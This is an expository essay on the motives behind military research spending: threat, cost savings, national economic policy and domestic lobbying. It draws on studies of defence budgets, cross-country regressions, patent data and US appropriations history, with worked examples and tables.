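Militaries most often hope to save money by replacing people. Suppose an army runs 50 depots, each with 200 clerks who cost $100,000 a year including housing and pensions. Software that did half their work would save $500 million a year. If the savings lasted ten years and the research had a one-in-five chance of success, the army could reasonably spend up to $1 billion on it, ignoring interest. If each clerk cost twice as much, the research would be worth twice as much. Economists call invention that responds to prices in this way induced innovation. Militaries have a further reason to replace people in combat jobs, because voters dislike casualties.

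Support work is a particularly good place to look for savings, partly because there is so much of it. In *Defence acquisition and procurement* (2022), Smith distinguishes buying a weapon from owning it. The B-52 bomber entered American service in 1955, and the air force hopes that new engines will keep it flying until 2050. That would mean 95 years of training crews, storing parts and repairing airframes. According to Dam's note, even in the middle of the Reagan build-up the big increases were going less to fighters and tanks than to "sustainability and readiness".

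Support staff also need support. If every person in a force needs half a person to supply food, fuel and repairs, then 100,000 fighters require a total force of 100,000 × 1/(1 − 0.5), or 200,000 people. A technology that cuts the requirement by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, reduces the total force to about 167,000 and the number of support staff by a third.

An army can tell fairly easily whether technology for supply and staff work is effective, because late deliveries are easy to count in peacetime. Success in combat, the main purpose of a military, is difficult to measure in advance, as Smith notes. Much supply and staff work also resembles civilian work, so researchers can often start from something that already works, which raises p. An enemy cannot directly cancel a saving in paperwork without breaking into the computers. A program that schedules cargo flights does not replace the pilots,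 so it avoids most of the resistance that Bellais described among services whose missions a new technology would change. DART, a planning tool that DARPA sponsored around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, fits this description.

Front-line weapons fit this model badly. Responsible Statecraft's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* points out that almost every new American weapon costs significantly more than the one it replaces, and that rising prices have led the Pentagon to buy far fewer than it planned. It bought 21 of 132 planned B-2 bombers, 187 of 750 F-22 fighters, and three of 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers. Cutting an order raises the price of each unit further, because the cost of development is spread over fewer of them. If development costs $20 billion, it adds about $150 million to the price of each aircraft in an order of 132, and about $950 million in an order of 21.

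A more expensive aircraft can save money if it does the work of four old ones, but designers do not usually seem to aim for that. Mary Kaldor called the late stage of weapons technology "baroque". According to a review of her work in The New York Review of Books, the makers of such weapons pursue a slightly better thrust-to-weight ratio in a jet engine more vigorously than a larger cut in its production cost. The extra thrust might appeal to a buyer worried about losing a dogfight, or to a contractor whose engineers know how to provide it, but not to a buyer trying to save money.

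### Paying for industry through defence

In the national-economy account, the gain comes from outside the defence budget. The argument starts from the fact that markets underfund research when firms can't capture enough of its benefits. Suppose research into a new material would cost a firm $100 million and bring the country $300 million in benefits. The firm expects to earn only $80 million, because competitors will copy the material and hire away some of its engineers. It will not do the research, although the country would gain a net $200 million. This problem is usually worst for basic research, because the results are so general that many others can use them.

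The argument justifies public money for research, but not military money in particular, since a civilian science agency could fund the same work, probably with less secrecy. The reason for going through defence is political, according to *Both Guns and Butter* from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation policy. It cites William Janeway's book *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, which argues that nations have seldom managed to give up consumption now for the uncertain later benefits of innovation, except as part of a "national mission". In the United States, that mission was building the nation in the late nineteenth century and winning the Cold War after the late 1940s.

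A politician who cares only about growth might therefore choose to fund defence research even if civilian research is more productive. Suppose a dollar of civilian research returns $3 but a bill to fund it has a one in ten chance of passing, while a dollar of defence research returns $1.50 and its bill has a nine in ten chance. The expected return per dollar is 30 cents for the civilian bill and $1.35 for the defence bill. ITIF recommends something close to this. It argues that the country should treat defence spending as a core part of its innovation policy because defence has strong support in both parties, while the political will to expand civilian agencies appears weak.

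In such a case, the threat wins votes for spending that has an economic purpose. In Janeway's argument, the national-economy account therefore depends on fear, because the mission loses its appeal without a believable enemy. ITIF says this happened when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Economists disagree about whether the method works. ITIF reports a study by Mirko Draca in which a 10% increase in military procurement led to a 0.7% increase in both company research and patenting, twice the effect of an equal increase in civilian sales. But Bellais cites Frank Lichtenberg's finding that defence R&D has essentially no effect on productivity growth. The Kiel Institute's *Guns and Growth* (2025) finds broad agreement that an economy expands to accommodate at least part of a military build-up, but disagreement over whether the spending stimulates or crowds out private activity. Low returns would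 not rule this motive out, because a legislator can act on a hope that turns out to be wrong.

Whether a government classifies expensive applied research can indicate why it funds the work. A government trying to help its industries wants domestic firms to read the results, whereas one that fears a rival will often want to keep them secret. Basic research is less informative, because even a government that fears a rival may publish it to attract good scientists.

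### The follow-on imperative and the limits of lobbying

Firms and towns that depend on military contracts may keep research going whether or not it saves money or helps anyone else. James Kurth named the follow-on imperative in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972). As a large contractor's current order runs out, it needs another to occupy its production line, trained workforce and designers. The government is reluctant to lose the line, so it orders a successor that the same plant can build. Kurth also described a "bail-out imperative", under which the government gives work to a producer in trouble. On this view, the best predictor of a new programme is when the old contract ends, and a rival's research should have little effect on the timing.

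In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984), Kurth tested the idea against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations, alongside strategic, bureaucratic and democratic explanations. The idea accounted for many of these decisions, but not easily for MIRV, the technology that lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Kurth found strategic and bureaucratic explanations more plausible for MIRV, and concluded that no single theory was enough. The MIRV exception matters for speculative research because MIRV changed the nuclear balance and was much more than a new version of an old product.

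Lobbying works because the gains go to a small group while the costs are spread across all taxpayers. An unnecessary order worth $1 billion costs each of 150 million taxpayers less than $7, and few of them will ever hear of it. In a town where the plant filling the order employs 5,000 people, it may be the main issue in the next election. According to a Cato Institute paper on defence contracting, prime contractors deliberately spread subcontracts so that more constituencies support a weapon.

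The officials who decide on a programme may sincerely believe in it. Smith describes a "conspiracy of optimism" that arises without anyone coordinating it. Politicians want to announce a project, the service wants the weapon, civil servants have a budget to spend and the firm wants the contract, so all of them tend to understate cost and difficulty. Most have moved to other jobs by the time they are proved wrong. This optimism affects every term of the investment condition. Suppose a project really has a one-in-ten chance of success and will cost $15 billion. With s at 0.5 and a defence bill of $100 billion, its expected saving is $5 billion. If its supporters put the chance at one in five and the cost at $10 billion, it appears to break even. A document that justifies research as a way to save money is therefore weak evidence that saving money was the motive.

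Gholz and Sapolsky doubt that these interests governed American procurement during the Cold War. In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* (1999), they argue that the Soviet threat made politicians respect military advice, and that the services' expertise restrained Congress's "pork barrel instincts", so the government often cancelled weapons that failed or that nobody needed. Contractors could fail too. In *The Defense Monopoly*, they recall that Curtiss-Wright was America's second-largest manufacturer in 1945 but nearly disappeared at the height of the Korean War build-up, after the air force and navy tired of its demands for subsidies. Vought, Republic and Fairchild left the military aircraft business during the Reagan years, despite ample defense funding, because their designs disappointed the services.

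The eight military aircraft lines, six private yards for large warships and five military helicopter lines open at the end of the Cold War were all still producing in 1999. This is roughly the opposite of what a theory of need would predict after the Soviet Union collapsed. The navy wanted to build all its submarines at Electric Boat in Connecticut. Congress insisted on a share for Newport News in Virginia, so each yard made part of every submarine and the two took turns welding the parts together. Sapolsky and Gholz conclude, directly against Kurth, that "it took the end of the Cold War" to guarantee that assembly lines would stay open.

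Lobbying did not preserve total spending, however, and more than a million employees of defence contractors lost their jobs after 1986. Threat still limited the total budget, while local interests mainly influenced how Congress divided the smaller sum. Gholz and Sapolsky's evidence comes from one case, the first decade after the Cold War, and they were campaigning for the government to buy out surplus factories. Still, strategic need can hardly explain how many production lines stayed open, since they found no "peer competitor" that justified the number. *The Many Lines of Defense* similarly describes American weapons buying as a shifting balance among companies, services and legislators.

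Speculative research fared badly under this arrangement. *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* explains that contractors have never made much money on R&D. In the 1980s, some took losses on development because the profits came from long production runs. When threats faded, contractors lobbied for production, which risked crowding research out of the budget. They may therefore strongly support development that leads to a large order but do little to support earlier work. Universities and laboratories have more reason to support early research because they sell research itself.

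Domestic interests do not always favour familiar equipment, because rivalry between the armed services can encourage new technology. Each service wants missions and money that another might take, and a new technology is one way to get them. Senior defence officials and the air force did not welcome such rivalry, but Sapolsky and Gholz credit it with quickly producing Polaris, the navy's submarine-launched ballistic missile. They contrast Polaris with JSTARS, an aircraft that tracks ground forces by radar, which was delayed by an attempt to suppress rivalry. The army had a workable system for light planes and helicopters, but officials forced the army into a joint project with the air force, which chose used Boeing 707s. Refurbishing each one cost much more than a new airliner, and by the time the aircraft were ready their electronics were several generations out of date.

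### Telling the accounts apart

The two motives are easier to separate when private firms start paying for the research themselves. Suppose a military project costs $10 billion and has an expected saving of $15 billion. If there is an even chance that industry will develop the same technology at about the same time anyway, the expected saving from the project falls to $7.5 billion, which is less than it costs. A government that wants cheap defence should then wait and buy the technology from industry. A government that fears a rival has a reason not to wait, because the rival can often buy the same product, leaving neither with a lead. It should instead fund technology that the market will not supply, or will not supply to it exclusively.

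In the table, the predictions for each account assume that its motive is the only one at work.

| Account | When research spending rises | Which technologies it favours | When a threat fades | When industry funds the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | After a rival's advance or a new danger, if there is still time for research to help | Those that could decide a war or that a rival may be developing, even at long odds | Spending falls, and speculative work loses its urgency | The state buys what it can but keeps paying for secret or exclusive work |
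| Cost of security | When wages, fuel or upkeep become dearer, or more forces are needed | Substitutes for labour and supplies, and weapons that cost the enemy more to counter than they cost to build | Spending falls with the size of the force, unless rising costs make up for it | The state stops paying for development and spends only on adapting the product |
| National economy | When growth slows or foreign competitors threaten home industries | General-purpose technologies whose results domestic firms can use | The state looks for another mission to justify the same research | The state moves its money to earlier research that firms still neglect |
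| Domestic interest | When large contracts are about to end, or when a service sees a chance to take a rival's mission | Successors to existing products, with work in many districts, and sometimes a service's bid for a new role | Production lines stay open and may squeeze research | Contractors and laboratories argue that the military needs its own version |

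## Comparisons across countries

If fear drives military spending, countries in danger should spend more than safe ones, and each country should spend more as its danger grows. Researchers have tested these predictions on samples of more than a hundred countries. Almost all of their studies try to explain total military spending or patents, so they provide only indirect evidence about speculative military research.

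### Danger and total spending

*The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. It measured threat as the probability, estimated in advance, that a country would enter a fatal dispute, meaning a military confrontation with another state in which someone dies. It used this estimate because a count of actual disputes could mislead. A war raises military spending whatever caused it, and a well-armed country may have few disputes because its arms deter other states.

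A working-paper version, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, describes the calculation. It starts with the probability of a fatal dispute between each pair of countries, estimated with a model that combines liberal theories of international relations, which stress democracy and trade, with realist theories, which stress power and alliances. The researchers then combine these probabilities into one annual figure for each country. Suppose a country's chances of a fatal dispute with three possible opponents are 1%, 2% and 3%. If the risks are independent, its chance of avoiding all three disputes is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 94%, so its threat level is about 6%.

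Each extra percentage point of threat raised military spending by 3%, after allowing for arms races, the spending of friendly countries, actual fighting, civil war, democracy and national output. A country whose threat level rose from 2% to 7% would raise a $10 billion budget to about $11.6 billion. If the relationship held at higher levels, doubling the budget would take a rise of about 23 points. The predicted threat also had more influence than several factors that could be known only afterwards.

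This is good evidence that danger affects the size of military budgets, but it does not show how the extra $1.6 billion is spent. A government might spend all of it on ammunition, or even close laboratories to buy more of it. Past arms purchases might also affect the measure of threat. If power makes disputes more likely, as some realist theories hold, a country that arms heavily may raise its own estimated danger, and part of the 3% would then reflect the effect of arms on threat.

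The cost-of-security account predicts the same rise, because a country in danger needs more defence whatever the price. A study would have to include both the danger and the price of defence to separate the two motives.

### Neighbours, rivals and income

Dunne and colleagues measured threat by other states' military spending. They tried to explain the share of GDP that 136 countries spent on their militaries from 1988 to 2003, mainly by comparing each country with itself over time. For 103 countries, leaving out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, they listed the states that affect each country's security, mostly neighbours and some regional powers. They classed the hostile ones as rivals.

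When the listed states together spent 10% more, a country's own military share rose by about 1.2%. Rivals' spending had no detectable further effect, although Richardson's model of arms races predicts that it should matter most. Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries may copy their neighbours' latest equipment, or that whole regions may face the same dangers, such as terrorism. Shared dangers did raise spending in a dozen Middle Eastern countries, where military shares were about 16% higher during the two Iraq crises than at other times.

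The researchers then estimated separately how each of 35 countries responded to its rivals' military spending. Eight clearly spent more when their rivals did, five clearly spent less, and the other 22 showed no clear response. Pakistan was among the five that spent less, although India and Pakistan had once been the best example of a Richardson arms race. Two of the three researchers had earlier found a clear effect of rivals' spending with a different dataset, so the result may depend on the data or the period.

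Such regressions can produce unreliable estimates. In one, being the enemy of a superpower appeared to halve a country's military share, but only four countries (Angola, Cambodia, Turkey and Serbia) had changed status during the period, and Dunne and colleagues thought the result might be an anomaly.

Income influenced military spending more consistently. Across the whole sample, a country whose economy grew by 10% spent about 9.5% more on its military. The table, calculated from Dunne and colleagues' estimates, shows how military spending changed in countries at four income levels.

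| Average income per person | When neighbours and regional powers spent 10% more | Further effect if rivals spent 10% more | When the country's own economy grew 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +3.6% | +0.4% | +5.6% |
| Lower middle | No clear effect | No clear effect | +5.9% |
| Upper middle | +1.6% | −0.2% | +10.3% |
| Highest | Not estimated | No clear effect | +0.2% |

Military spending in the richest countries hardly responded to economic growth. It seemed to respond mainly to major security events, such as the end of the Cold War and the crises over Iraq. These countries fund most research, and their spending pattern fits the threat account. But legislatures usually set budgets before they know how fast the economy will grow, so year-to-year comparisons may understate the influence of income. Rich countries can also afford larger forces and better laboratories than poor ones, so a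 correlation across countries between arms and research could come from wealth alone.

Military budgets also change slowly. Once Dunne and colleagues allowed for the previous year's military share, their estimate of the long-run effect of a 10% rise in neighbours' spending fell from 1.2% to about 0.5%. Lobbying could explain why one budget resembles the last, but so could long contracts or a steady threat. Their equations include no measure of the price of soldiers or weapons, so they don't test the cost-of-security account.

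Skogstad (2015), in *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era*, reached a similar result for 124 countries between 1993 and 2008. He modelled each country's military spending as a share of GDP, using a weighted average of other countries' shares. His preferred weights depend on whether the countries could reach each other with military force. A landlocked state such as Bhutan would have little reason to react to Kyrgyzstan. Military shares rose and fell together among countries within reach of each other. Shares were high in the Middle East and north-west Africa, and low in parts of Central America and sub-Saharan Africa. Neighbours may be reacting to each other or to a shared event, such as a civil war or a rise in oil prices.

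### Elections and other domestic causes

Several Cold War studies that Skogstad reviews found that domestic conditions explained military budgets better than foreign ones did. Nincic and Cusack reported in 1979 that spending rose ahead of elections. Cusack and Ward found in 1981 that elections, swings in demand and general economic conditions explained American, Soviet and Chinese budgets better than foreign factors did. In 1982, Griffin, Wallace and Devine found that models with inflation, unemployment, GDP and the size of government did better than models with foreign factors alone. Ostrom compared a domestic model with a foreign one in 1977 and concluded that both performed rather poorly.

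These results conflict less with those of Nordhaus and colleagues than they seem to. A study of one superpower over time examines how its budget changed from year to year. The danger from the other superpower may have been much the same in two years, even if only one of them came before an election. A study of 165 countries also compares countries with each other. Israel spends more than Costa Rica, for example, and faces far more danger. Threat could therefore set the general level of spending while elections affect its timing.

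Spending that rises before elections supports the domestic-interest account, but probably not as an explanation for funding speculative research, because an order for trucks will bring jobs to a politician's district sooner than a physics grant will.

Democracy seems to lower military spending, which Dunne and colleagues call one of the most consistent results in the field. In their figures, moving from the bottom to the top of a standard 21-point scale of democracy would cut the military share by about 14%. *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment* points out that lower tension can't explain all of the fall in military budgets, because many governments also needed to repair their public finances.

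### Threat and national innovation

Studies of innovation come closer to measuring research, although most count civilian inventions as well as military ones. Taylor's theory of creative insecurity predicts more innovation in countries that face external threats. He compared countries' innovation rates from 1975 to 1995 with their involvement in military disputes, which he graded from no action, through threats, displays and uses of force, to war. Countries involved in higher-level disputes tended to innovate more, but the correlations were all below about 0.35, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries.

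This work measures innovation by patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cite. *National Innovation Rates* (Taylor, 2007), which covers the same period, explains that simple counts would treat trivial inventions like major ones. About 100 countries had ten or fewer patents in that period, so the comparison mostly concerns a few dozen industrial economies. Taylor's list of the most innovative countries includes Sweden and Switzerland, neither of which fought a war in those years. His list of the countries that improved fastest, which includes Taiwan, South Korea and Israel, fits the theory much better. Perhaps the threat of war does more to make countries catch up than to keep them in the lead.

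Those three countries also had close ties to the United States. In the 2007 paper, Taylor combined several such ties into one index, including science students at American universities, imports of American machinery and investment by American firms. Countries with more of these ties innovated more, even after he allowed for democracy and free markets. A threatened country might therefore become inventive because a powerful protector gives it access to universities and factories, even if its own government pays for no speculative research.

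Research on alliances supports this possibility. According to a notice from Georgia Tech, "Innovation and Alliances" (2017), by Jon Schmid, Matthew Brummer and Taylor, found that security ties with the United States had a positive effect on national innovation. Brummer's University of Tokyo dissertation, *International Relations and National Innovation* (2020), measured such ties by joint military exercises, official military visits and formal alliances. It found that alliances had a large positive effect on innovation in general but did not lead to military innovation, while threats had a large positive effect on both.

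Brummer's result is among the most direct evidence for the threat account in this literature, because he counted weapons patents separately. He measured threat in three ways: an index of the power of states whose foreign policies differ from the country's own (1974 to 2001), international crises (1974 to 2008), and militarised disputes (1974 to 2008). Alliances did not raise military innovation, possibly because an ally can buy American weapons instead of inventing its own.

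Weapons patents are a poor record of speculative research because they include minor improvements, such as a slightly better rifle sight, and may miss work done in secret laboratories. If the states that feel most threatened are also the most secretive, patents undercount their work and Brummer's estimate is too low.

Brummer also found that threats, alliances and innovation determine one another. A new weapon may create the threat, as in the security dilemma. He estimated the relationships in the short run and with delays of five and ten years. The delays help establish which came first, but many rivalries last much longer than ten years, and a threat in 1980 may result from weapons built in 1965.

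A threatened country also needs the means to innovate. In another dissertation, according to Georgia Tech, Schmid proposed that a state's output of new military technology depends mainly on the threats it faces and its infrastructure for innovation. If so, a poor country with dangerous neighbours would mostly have to import its weapons.

China fits the threat explanation only in part. *Insecurity and Ambition* found some support for the prediction that China would invest more in innovation when foreign threats outweighed domestic ones. But China's research spending also rose as a share of its economy when foreign threats were falling and the country was stable at home. The study's title names ambition as the second motive, and a desire for growth or status could explain research that wasn't driven by fear.

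Milner and Solstad examined the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and two centuries. Countries adopted new technology faster when world power was less concentrated in a few states, and changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. The study has more than 90,000 observations, but the concentration of power is the same for every country in a given year. The data therefore contain only about 200 values of it and far fewer large shifts, any of which might have coincided with some other cause, such as a boom in trade.

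### The problem of measuring threat

None of these measures captures exactly what the threat account means by fear. A count of disputes includes those a country started itself, and powerful states get into disputes far from home that barely endanger their own territory. One cannot tell from a rival's budget whether the money is for an invasion or for coastal defences. The predicted probabilities of Nordhaus and colleagues avoid some of these faults, but they are statistical estimates of a country's danger based on fifty years of data, and the minister who set the budget may have seen that danger very differently.

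Douch and Solomon (2016), in *Middle Power Nations*, list income, threats and alliances among the standard drivers of military spending, and ask how a nation perceives threat. Random errors in measuring threat would make its effect look smaller than it is, so weak results do not refute the threat account. Systematic errors are a more serious problem. For example, large states tend to have both more disputes and more scientists, so measuring threat by counting disputes could exaggerate its effect.

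Dispute counts and military budgets don't capture fear of technical surprise, which is their most important omission where research is concerned. A government may worry about what a distant country's physicists are doing even if the two countries have no quarrel. A count of disputes would then show no threat, and budgets would show little if the rival's programme were small or secret.

### How firms respond to foreign danger

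Private firms also react to danger abroad. *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) combines data on American patents with annual ratings of political risk in 147 countries since 1984. The ratings cover dangers such as internal conflict and expropriation, so the study concerns the loss of foreign supplies more than the threat of invasion.

To calculate each industry's exposure, the researchers squared the share of American imports that came from each country, multiplied it by that country's risk, and added up the results. Squaring gives extra weight to dependence on one supplier. If a country has a risk rating of 1, getting 20% of imports there adds 0.04 to an industry's exposure, while getting 80% there adds 0.64. In the main tests, the researchers fixed import shares at their pre-2000 levels so that changes in exposure came from events abroad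 and not from firms switching suppliers.

When an industry's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its patents rose by about 22%. Patents about minerals rose by 27% on a corresponding measure based on where the deposits lie. The increase included highly cited and groundbreaking patents. Patents did not rise before the risk did, and risk in the countries that buy an industry's exports had no effect. These two checks support the causal claim more strongly than a simple comparison of countries could.

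Firms produced nearly all of the increase in patents. Universities also patented more, but patents assigned to the government did not rise, and the effect on patents from government-funded research was smaller than the overall effect. Patenting also rose in industries that the US government had not labelled critical. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that government money may have helped firms in ways that patent records don't show.

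Firms responded much more strongly to risk in non-allied countries than in allied ones, where there was often no detectable response. Government trade restrictions probably explain part of the difference. After a rise in risk, new restrictions were nearly 15 percentage points more likely between non-allies than between allies. Firms did not cut back much when the danger passed.

These findings complicate the national comparisons. If firms invent more when foreign supplies look unsafe, a threatened country's patents can rise even if its government has funded nothing new. In this case, the political danger creates an economic incentive, because firms want to avoid losing an input or paying far more for it.

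Other evidence suggests that companies innovate less when geopolitical risk is high. ASIS International's *How Geopolitical Risk Derails Innovation* reports on research that compared company patents with the Federal Reserve's index of geopolitical risk. A 1% rise in the index reduced the patents a company filed the following year by 0.18%, and companies filed fewer patents for new, rapidly evolving technologies.

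Both results could be true, because Flynn and colleagues removed anything that affected all industries in the same year and measured whether exposed industries gained relative to others. Firms could cut their total research in a tense year while shifting the rest towards the supplies most at risk. If companies avoid uncertain projects in such years, a government that fears a rival's breakthrough has more reason to fund those projects itself.

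### Military research as the outcome

Cross-country studies of what determines military research spending appear to be rare. Economists have more often studied its effects, for instance on private research in OECD countries. *The political economy of public research* (Filippetti, 2022) may be the closest equivalent, but it covers all publicly funded research, including civilian work, in 41 countries. Public research spending was higher in countries with parliamentary government, proportional representation, two legislative chambers and broad civic organisations. These features seldom change, so they explain lasting differences between countries better than rises and falls within one.

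A direct test would need military research budgets from many countries, with early research separated from late development, along with measures of danger and of what soldiers and equipment cost. It would also need countries where danger and cost had changed independently. Secrecy would remain an obstacle, because the programmes governments fund out of the greatest fear are likely to be missing from published budgets.

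## Research budgets over time, the reasons given and the returns earned

The United States publishes enough about its budgets for economists to trace its research spending over decades and compare each large change with what politicians said at the time. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) did this for the years 1947 to 2019 in *The Returns to Government R&D*, mainly to find out whether government research makes the economy more productive. Congress sometimes funds research to revive a weak economy, which might then recover for other reasons, so they had to establish why each change happened and set those cases aside.

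### What officials said about 257 budget changes

The economists Fieldhouse and Mertens collected Congress's research appropriations for five agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its predecessors, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. These agencies usually account for about 90% of federal research spending. The economists then picked out every year in which an agency's research money rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation, because the intent behind smaller changes is harder to establish. They found 257 such changes, about two-thirds of them increases.

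For each change, they read the president's budget, the State of the Union address and any statement the president made on signing or vetoing a bill. They also read the reports and hearings of the House and Senate appropriations committees, and checked them against newspaper coverage and *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of what Congress did. They then judged whether the change was a response to short-run economic conditions.

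In a companion paper, *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, Fieldhouse and Mertens count 218 changes for the same agencies and years. The totals may differ because the main paper treats the Energy Department's weapons and civilian work separately, so the department can contribute two changes in a single year.

Of the 257 changes, 46 were responses to short-run economic conditions. For example, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health more money in the 2009 stimulus package and raised funding for energy research after the oil shock of the 1970s. Early in the Reagan administration, it cut funding for civilian research to reduce the deficit and inflation. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no case in which Congress raised research funding because a boom had increased tax revenue.

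The other 211 changes had different motives, many of them civilian, such as curing cancer. The defence changes often followed worries about a rival's capabilities, such as the supposed Soviet lead in ballistic missiles. Some carried out the policy of a new administration, as in Reagan's military build-up, and others responded to a new threat, as in the war on terror. The government also changed its research when it ratified or left arms treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences. Congress made some cuts to reduce the deficit over the long term, as under the Budget Control Act of 2011.

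Soviet missiles and terrorism fit the threat account well. Reagan's build-up is harder to classify because the Soviet Union was about as dangerous as it had been before he took office, but he took a graver view of it than his predecessor had. Leaving a treaty can also open up a line of research even if no rival has done anything new. The deficit cuts count against a simple threat account, since Congress was saving money for reasons unrelated to foreign powers.

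Fear of a rival can also increase civilian budgets. Fieldhouse and Mertens list Sputnik and the creation of NASA among the changes in civilian budgets, and NASA received the largest share of the civilian increases. A study of Pentagon budgets alone would miss research that Congress funded because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union.

Few changes to research budgets were attempts to manage the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest this is because research is a small part of the federal budget, its early benefits go mostly to highly skilled workers, and it is unlikely to affect the economy much before the next election.

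The 211 changes may still have had economic motives, because the test covered only short-run conditions such as recessions, inflation and energy shocks. A change meant to build up the electronics industry over twenty years, or to favour a contractor, would have counted as unrelated to those conditions. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that research policy may respond to slow trends in productivity or to new technologies that already look promising. Public documents are also weak evidence about lobbying, because people who want a contract also cite foreign threats.

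The method also misses stable budgets, because it classifies only large changes. If a laboratory's supporters in Congress protect its budget for thirty years, there is no such change to classify, even though that stability would be expected under the domestic-interest account.

### After the Cold War

Changes in research spending after a danger passes are better evidence of why governments fund research than the reasons officials give. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) reports that American defence research spending fell from more than 0.8% of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45% in 2001. Defence dominated federal research spending in the 1980s but fell to about half of it in the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development* (2006).

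The end of the Cold War cut defence research by nearly half as a share of the economy, but by only about a quarter in constant dollars between 1987 and 1996. The fall fits the threat account. It also fits the cost-of-security account, because a smaller force leaves less money to save.

France and Germany, like the United States, reduced defence research after the Cold War. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American defence research climbed back to 0.59% of GDP by 2008 and French defence research also rose, while Germany went on shrinking its armed forces. Japan spent very little on military research because its constitution commits it to pacifism, but it started a surveillance satellite programme after North Korea tested missiles in the late 1990s. Of the cases Moretti and colleagues describe, Japan's is the clearest example of a specific threat leading to a specific research programme.

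Spain's military research spending had less to do with foreign danger. It rose sharply after a conservative government with a new defence policy took office in 1996, and the financial crisis of 2008 forced the country to cut research contracts.

Research spending can also fall because major projects have been completed. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute much of the decline in American government research since the late 1960s to cuts at the Pentagon and NASA, which Congress made after the moon landing and the deployment of the nuclear triad (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines). The Soviet Union still existed, but the largest projects it had prompted were complete. A fall in spending is therefore weak evidence on its own that fear has faded.

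### Old projects and new enemies

In *Defense R&D Policy in the Anti-Terrorist Era* (2003), the economist Manuel Trajtenberg explained that the United States continued to spend heavily in the 1990s on "legacy" projects conceived a decade or more earlier. Their costs grew as they moved from research to development and testing, although the enemy had changed and the need for them had virtually vanished.

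Research spending can rise even if officials have no new fear and make no new decision. Suppose a new fighter project costs $100 million a year for its first five years, $500 million a year for the next five, and $2 billion a year for the five after that. If the enemy it is meant to fight collapses in year six, the Pentagon will have spent only about $1 billion of the $13 billion total by the end of that year. Annual spending will still quadruple in year eleven unless someone cancels the project.

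Trajtenberg also estimated the stock of defence research that each major power built up between 1991 and 2000. He added up each year's spending and wrote off 15% a year as knowledge went out of date. In 1998 dollars, the United States added $197 billion, Britain $18 billion and Russia $7 billion. The American figure was 28 times Russia's, and an arms race between the two former enemies cannot explain a gap that large.

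Insurance against a future rival might be a reason to fund military research. Trajtenberg calculated that China would have to devote 4% of its GDP to defence research to match American spending, which he considered farfetched. But he assumed that China's economy was a tenth the size of America's, and it has since grown far beyond that. Both a planner who kept laboratories open in the 1990s in case a rival emerged and a contractor who only wanted the work could now claim to have been right.

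Trajtenberg then examined whether the September 2001 attacks had changed the research budget. He classified 369 of the 798 items in the Pentagon's annual research listing with the help of Israeli air force officers. Those 369 items covered about 90% of the money. When it was unclear whether an item belonged with the big weapons, he put it under "miscellaneous" to avoid favouring his own argument. The table is based on his figures.

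| Type of research | FY2001, $ billion | FY2003, $ billion | Change | Share in FY2001 | Share in FY2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big weapon systems | 10.8 | 13.8 | +28% | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Ballistic missile defence | 4.3 | 6.8 | +59% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| Intelligence | 3.0 | 4.5 | +52% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Anti-terrorism | 0.8 | 1.4 | +85% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Miscellaneous | 12.1 | 14.4 | +19% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
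| Not classified | 4.5 | 4.2 | −7% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Total | 35.4 | 45.1 | +28% | 100% | 100% |

Big weapon systems kept almost exactly the same share of the budget. They took 31% of the $9.8 billion increase, compared with 22% for intelligence and anti-terrorism together. Trajtenberg's main example was the F-22, a fighter designed to defeat a new generation of Soviet aircraft that never appeared. He argued that such weapons could do little to deter suicide attackers, and that finding terrorists was much harder than defeating them once found.

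The figures partly support Trajtenberg's complaint about inertia, but intelligence and anti-terrorism research grew by 59% in two years, about twice as fast as the total. He acknowledged that new programmes take time to start, and that NASA's budget took about three years to grow after Sputnik. His figures leave out the Central Intelligence Agency's science directorate and the new Department of Homeland Security, both of which probably paid for the kind of work he wanted. The new threat seems to have affected new money quickly but projects already under way very little.

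The rise in missile defence spending suggests that the attacks of September 2001 don't explain the whole increase that followed, since interceptors are no use against hijacked airliners. The United States was also leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at the time, which Fieldhouse and Mertens list as a separate motive for defence research.

### Effects on firms' own research

The national-economy account would be more plausible if military research helped the rest of the economy. It could do so by leading firms to spend more of their own money on research, which economists call crowding in. A laboratory built for a military contract may also serve the firm's civilian projects, and other firms may learn from the results. But if engineers are scarce, the government may just hire them away from private work, which is called crowding out.

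Moretti and colleagues studied 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. Governments might favour industries that are already growing, or prop up those in trouble, so simply comparing industries that received more research money with those that received less could mislead. They therefore predicted each industry's funding from its country's total defence research spending and the industry's usual share of it. If aerospace usually gets half of the money and textiles 1%, a war that adds $1 billion to the total should bring aerospace about $500 million and textiles about $10 million, whatever the prospects of either. For most countries they based the industry shares on American and French data, so a country's own industrial troubles were less likely to affect the prediction.

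One study found that a 10% increase in government research money led to 5 to 6% more private research in the same industry a year later. In a separate analysis of French firms, the increase was 1.2%. The study suggests that the industry figure may be higher because other firms in the industry benefit too.

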